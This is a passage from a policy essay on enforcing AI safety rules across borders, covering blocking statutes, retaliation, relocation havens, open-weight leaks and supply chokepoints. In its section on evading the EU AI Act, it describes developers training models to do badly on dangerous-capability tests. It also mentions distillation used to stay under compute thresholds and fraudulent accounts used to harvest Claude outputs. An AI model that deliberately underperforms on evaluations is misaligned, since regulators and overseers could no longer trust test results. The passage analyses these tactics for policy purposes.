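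The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does much worse. It treated foreigners differently from Americans, and Anthropic had no published standard to check its safeguards against. American export law also shields many such decisions from ordinary judicial review. The best defence of the directive is urgency. A judge who believed that Fable 5 could help create a serious cyber weapon might accept an immediate ban if the government gave reasons and a hearing within days. A stricter judge would object even to the initial ban, because a narrower order might have been enough.

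Refusing to sell chips to a non-party is the hardest case. The shrimp rulings suggest that the coalition should supply a state that meets its safety standards, even one that has not signed the treaty. The Montreal Protocol made a similar exception for non-members that obeyed its limits. The coalition could also let hospitals and universities in other non-parties rent computing power under supervision. But an exporter cannot easily recover a chip if the buyer later breaks its promises, and a judge who gave that risk great weight might allow a broader ban than trade law normally permits.

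GATT restricts export bans as well as import bans, but it has an exception for essential security interests. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could check whether the conditions for that exception existed. A judge who followed the panel would ask the coalition for evidence of a security emergency. The United States insists that each government decides for itself whether the conditions exist, which would leave the matter to the coalition.

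If coalition members kept training the kinds of model they wanted to prevent in B, either judge might suspect them of protecting their own industry. The United States at least required American shrimp boats to use the same devices.

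## Where enforcement fails: retaliation, relocation and open-weight models

### Laws that forbid obedience

The host state can answer a foreign safety order by making it illegal to obey. A law that does this, or that denies foreign rules any effect in local courts, is called a blocking statute. The EU adopted one in 1996, after the United States passed laws punishing foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the American laws it lists, and European courts may not enforce judgments based on those laws. In 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, the EU added to the list the sanctions the US was reimposing.

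Telekom Deutschland, a German phone company, was soon caught between the two sets of rules. It supplied phone and internet services to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, and cancelled the contracts in 2018 as the American sanctions returned. Its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its turnover in the United States. Bank Melli sued, and a Hamburg court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply the blocking statute. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), a press summary, gives three main answers:

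- The ban on complying with American law applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything.
- A company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if it appears to have done so to obey the American law, it has to prove otherwise.
- A court may declare the cancellation void, unless this would cause the company disproportionate loss. It should also consider whether the company asked the European Commission for an exemption.

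The third answer weakens the statute most where the American threat is greatest, because a company with more to lose in the United States has a better excuse for obeying American law. Germany also caps fines for breaching the statute at only €500,000. European companies have generally obeyed the American sanctions and accepted the risk of a European penalty.

An AI laboratory would probably make a similar comparison. If state B banned its laboratories from answering the European Commission's questions, a laboratory with most of its customers in Europe might answer anyway, while one that sold mainly in B would stay silent.

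China can impose heavier penalties. Its commerce ministry issued blocking rules in 2021, and in April 2026 its cabinet, the State Council, added a broader regulation, Decree 835. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, officials first decide whether a foreign measure is improper, partly by asking whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct. Once they identify a measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Foreign companies that promote it can go on a "Malicious Entity List" and lose their assets in China or the right to trade there. A Chinese company can also sue anyone who harms it by obeying the measure.

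In May 2026 China's commerce ministry used its blocking powers to tell Chinese citizens and companies not to recognise, enforce or comply with American sanctions on five refineries accused of dealing in Iranian oil. The same powers could also hinder the enforcement of AI rules. If a cloud provider with data centres in Frankfurt and Shanghai cut off a Beijing laboratory on EU orders, the laboratory could sue in China, where a court could seize the provider's servers. The provider might then have to choose between the two markets.

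Decree 835 also gives foreign governments an argument against Chinese objections to extraterritorial regulation. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, observes that the decree expressly affirms China's own extraterritorial jurisdiction for the first time. China can still object to a particular foreign law, but it cannot consistently object to regulating conduct abroad in principle.

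A government with a large market can sometimes overcome another country's blocking law by threatening to exclude that country's companies and then negotiating. For years China kept American inspectors from examining the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove these companies from American exchanges if inspections remained impossible for three years. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the American audit regulator said it had complete access for the first time. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong under an agreement between the two governments, so the auditors no longer had to break one country's law to obey the other's. AI evaluators could use a similar arrangement, but only if the laboratory's government would lose as much from exclusion as China would have.

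An enforcer may get some warning of a blocking order, such as a ministry opening an inquiry into the foreign rule or companies starting to ask for exemptions. That is a good time to offer the host government a part in the inspection, because the government will find it harder to back down once it has forbidden companies to comply.

### Whether retaliation changes what regulators do

In 2010 Congress passed the SPEECH Act, which bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost in an American court too. The Act followed a case in which a Saudi businessman sued the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld in London over a book that had sold 23 copies in England. Britain made such lawsuits harder in 2013, although British writers and scientists had also campaigned for the change. The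 SPEECH Act covers only defamation, so it would not protect an AI developer from a safety fine, but Congress could pass a similar law for AI.

More recent retaliation has targeted individuals. On 23 December 2025 the US government announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans Over Alleged Pressure* reports that the State Department threatened to ban others who "do not reverse course". According to Fortune (2025), President Macron called the bans intimidation and the European Commission promised to defend its "regulatory autonomy". The Rio Times' *U.S. Visa Bans Escalate Clash Over Free Speech Rules in Europe* reports that an American judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining or deporting one of the five,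 Imran Ahmed.

The visa bans do not seem to have stopped European regulators. Eight months later the Commission sent its first AI Act questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ofcom continued to fine American websites. But a regulator that quietly drops a case leaves little evidence, so nobody knows how many investigations the threat of a ban has prevented.

There is better evidence that trade threats work. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to comply with the EU's emissions rules for airlines, and it also held up orders for Airbus aircraft. That September the US Senate passed a bill to let the government forbid American airlines to comply as well. In November the Commission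 proposed suspending the rules for flights to and from Europe. It cited progress towards a global agreement, but the threats probably helped.

In both cases, retaliation threatened a large and immediate loss, and the government could end the dispute by dropping one measure. The United States has made similar threats over digital regulation. In December 2025 its trade office named European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, that could face restrictions in America if the EU did not change course. Bloomberg Government's *US, EU Feuds on Digital Rules Set to Erupt in 2026* (2025) cites an analyst's warning that the visa dispute could affect trade talks and more than $400 billion of digital trade.

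A coalition can spread the cost of retaliation by taking a decision jointly and promising to help any member that suffers for it. Since December 2023, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument has also allowed it to answer economic pressure with tariffs or limits on foreign services. But the member states that export most to the United States may hesitate to approve such a response.

An international enforcement body can itself be sanctioned. On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court (ICC) on its sanctions list, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. American citizens and companies now need a licence to deal with the court. Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) explains that a temporary licence allows existing dealings to continue for 180 days, to give the court's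 member states time to address American concerns.

Belgium and Slovenia asked the EU to use its blocking statute in June 2025, when the US sanctioned four of the court's judges (Gulf Today, *EU urged to activate laws to block US sanctions against ICC judges*, 2025). *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) argues that the Commission should use the statute before the licence expires. On 4 December the EU's justice commissioner still would not say whether the Commission would use it (News, *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions*, 2026). The Commission had told European companies that they should keep serving the court, which leaves a bank with American business in much the same position as Telekom Deutschland.

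It is unclear whether sanctions have influenced the ICC. In September 2021, five months after President Biden lifted an earlier round of sanctions, its prosecutor gave low priority to alleged crimes by American forces in Afghanistan, citing limited resources. An international AI inspectorate could reduce its exposure to such sanctions by arranging to use banks and software outside the United States before it acts against an American laboratory.

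### Moving out of reach

A laboratory might also look for a place where no state's law seems to apply. HavenCo tried this in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform about 12 kilometres off the English coast. Roy Bates had occupied the platform in 1967 and declared it an independent country. HavenCo rented out computer servers there and promised to ignore other countries' courts. It banned only child pornography, spam and hacking.

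Sealand's legal position was weak. Britain extended its territorial waters from three to twelve nautical miles in 1987, which put the platform inside them. But Britain never had to raid it, because HavenCo failed as a business. In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), the American law professor James Grimmelmann describes how HavenCo attracted only a handful of customers, mainly gambling sites. Its internet connection was slow and unreliable, and everything had to come by boat or helicopter. Most people who wanted lax rules could rent a cheaper server in an ordinary country. Those with money or staff in a stricter country still risked enforcement there, wherever their servers were.

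HavenCo also had to answer to Sealand's own government, the Bates family, who objected to a planned video service because they feared trouble with Britain. Co-founder Ryan Lackey left in 2002, and the company's website disappeared in 2008.

Other supposed havens also have a state with legal power over them, and all need supplies from outside.

| Place | Whose law applies | What a laboratory there still needs from outside |
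|---|---|---|
| Special economic zone | The host state's, except where it grants exemptions | Chips, internet cables, often electricity |
| Platform within 200 nautical miles of a coast | The coastal state's | Chips, fuel, staff, a data link |
| Ship on the high seas | The flag state's | The same, and a port for repairs |
| Data centre in orbit | The state that registered the satellite | Chips, rockets, radio frequencies, ground stations |

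A host state can withdraw a special zone's privileges, but the investors may seek compensation. Honduras let investors set up largely self-governing zones under a 2013 law, and the best known, Próspera, attracted companies offering experimental medical treatments. Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company behind Próspera responded with an investment claim of about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's yearly output. A small state that promised an AI laboratory freedom from regulation could face a similar claim if it later tried to introduce safety rules, so other governments should try to intervene before the state signs a contract with the laboratory.

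Any country's navy may board a ship that flies no state's flag, though lawyers disagree about what else the navy may do. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires each state to authorise and continually supervise its companies' activities in space, but no general treaty requires a state to supervise an AI laboratory on the ground.

Computing in orbit is also still far too small for frontier training. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100, which would need about 800 years to complete a training run at the EU's threshold. SpaceX plans something much larger, and in January 2026 it asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Because SpaceX needs that permission, the United States would have considerable control over them.

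Ordinary countries are therefore the more likely refuge, since they have power stations, cables and airports. Large chip orders or electricity contracts in a country with few AI companies may be an early sign of a move. The enforcing state can then warn suppliers and remind its citizens of any ban on working there.

### Staying within the letter of the law

Many companies could avoid the EU's AI Act without relocating. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes ways of following the Act's wording while defeating its purpose, which it calls "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. It cites estimates that complying can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. Companies have a reason to look for loopholes because of these costs and the heavy fines they can face for breaking the Act.

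They sort the methods by what the company hopes to gain. A company may try to leave the Act's scope altogether. For example, software outside Europe could rank job applicants, and a person there could read the ranking and send only a decision to an employer in Berlin. The company could argue that the employer received a human's decision and that nobody in Europe used the software's output. But the human review would do little for the applicants if the person approved whatever the software suggested.

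A company may instead claim an exemption, for example by describing commercial development as scientific research, or by publishing a model under an open licence while withholding what others need to use it. Yew and colleagues compare the first tactic with Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exception for science.

The remaining methods keep a product in a less regulated category. A developer could train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous skills, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass emissions tests. It could stay under the 10²⁵ threshold by using a large model to teach a smaller one (distillation). It could also spread training over so many machines that the total computation would be hard to add up. A business that adapts someone else's high-risk system may change only the written instructions, hoping to avoid the duties that come with a "substantial modification".

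Yew and colleagues admit that most of these are predictions. They had little evidence that companies were doing these things, and courts had not yet interpreted the Act. Judges may well reject the more artificial arrangements, since the Act's rule on output is meant to prevent circumvention. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its abilities justify this, and its 2025 guidelines count some of the computation used to produce training data towards the threshold.

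A cluster of models just under a threshold would be a warning sign. If ten developers reported training runs of between 9 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations and hardly any reported slightly more, the AI Office would have good reason to inspect the models below the threshold. Yew and colleagues also recommend independent risk assessments and clearer technical standards. Loopholes are easier to fix than cross-border problems because the EU can amend its own rules without another country's consent.

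### When copies are already in circulation

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, an order to its developer can no longer stop them from using it. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a link to a copy that anyone could download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the file remained available through networks in which users send pieces of it directly to one another.

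A restriction on a closed model loses much of its value when an open model can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had found gaps of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. The two estimates used different methods, so they do not prove that open models were catching up that quickly.

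Hacking tests from 2026 allow a rough check of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company, although the best got more than halfway. In July the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a similar simulation once. If the two simulations are comparable, Kimi K3 was less than four months behind any public closed model in reaching this level. The gap was clearly wider for building exploits, where Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models.

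If open models trail closed ones by *L* months on a particular dangerous skill, and a government restricts a closed model *t* months after its release, even a permanent restriction limits access to that skill for at most *L* − *t* months, because an open model will offer it by then. With a four-month lag, a ban on release day limits access for at most four months, and a ban one month later for at most three. With a one-year lag, the maximums are twelve and eleven months.

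In even a few months, software companies could fix weaknesses that the new model can find, and laboratories that make DNA could improve their checks on orders. The restriction may also lengthen the lag, because some open-model developers train their models on closed models' answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the restriction keeps such accounts away from the newest model, open-model developers have less to copy. But it may also drive paying customers and investors towards those developers.

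Governments can exert some control through hosting services and cloud providers, because the strongest open models are very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, a common level of compression, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and would need 18 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold them. Few people own that much hardware, so most would use a hosting service, which a government could order to keep the safeguards in place or drop the model.

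Such an order would inconvenience ordinary users more than determined criminals. A criminal could rent 18 chips for only $54 an hour, at $3 each, in a country that ignored the order. Developers may also publish smaller models with many of the same skills. Banning banks and public agencies from using an untested model would reduce its developer's business, but it would not stop an attacker from using the model.

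The best time to act is before a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online 11 days before its deadline for publishing the weights, and British and American testers reported their results with four days left. The testers had no power to delay Moonshot, but a government could have used that time to negotiate or to warn companies to strengthen their defences. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can improve its own containment of AI systems, whether or not it has a frontier model.

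### When the target finds another supplier

Even a successful cutoff can make the next one less effective. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why some states can use international networks against others. Payments, internet traffic and other exchanges tend to pass through a few central points, because users gain from joining a system that many others already use. A state with legal power over such a point can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The state also needs institutions that can use this power, so hosting a large company is not enough.

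SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, shows both effects. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012 the EU made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, which badly damaged Iran's foreign trade.

When a country enforces rules through a central point that other countries depend on, they have a reason to stop depending on it. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia built a domestic payment system and introduced its own card, Mir, in 2015. The withdrawal of both American companies in 2022 was therefore much less disruptive than it would have been in 2014. Russians could keep paying by card at home, though mostly not abroad.

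The ICC has begun to make similar changes. UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position* reports that the court has switched to open-source software and stopped relying on dollars or American banks. It now works with only a few banks willing to process payments without American links.

China's chip industry shows how slow and partial a replacement can be. After the 2020 cutoff, Huawei's revenue did not come close to its earlier peak until 2024, and the recovery came partly from phones with Chinese-made chips. China still depends on foreign machines to make the most advanced chips. It had made domestic chips a national goal by 2015, so American controls were not the only cause of its efforts. But the controls probably gave Chinese companies more reason to buy local chips they would otherwise have rejected as inferior.

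For most countries, building a frontier AI model would be harder still. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of keeping up with the leaders multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, it would rise to between 8 and 43 times its starting level during a three-year national project. A smaller country can more realistically run open-weight models in its own data centres, or share a project with its neighbours. It would then be less exposed to an American cutoff, but it might rely on Chinese developers to keep publishing their weights.

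An enforcer can estimate how much future leverage it will lose by using a chokepoint. Suppose control over a supply is worth 10 a year to a coalition, and other countries will need eight years to replace that supply, so the remaining leverage is worth 80. If using the chokepoint once makes them hurry and finish in five years, the coalition loses 30, so it should use the chokepoint only for a gain of more than 30. If the other countries are already building as fast as they can, the coalition can use the chokepoint without losing any future leverage, and waiting would waste leverage that will soon disappear.

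The coalition can tell which case it faces by watching what other countries spend. New subsidies, rules that make public agencies buy local products, and banks testing a second payment system suggest that countries are preparing to do without the supply. A written promise to supply any laboratory that passes agreed tests could slow those preparations, but only if buyers believe it. After the events of June 2026, European governments would probably want compensation written into the contract.
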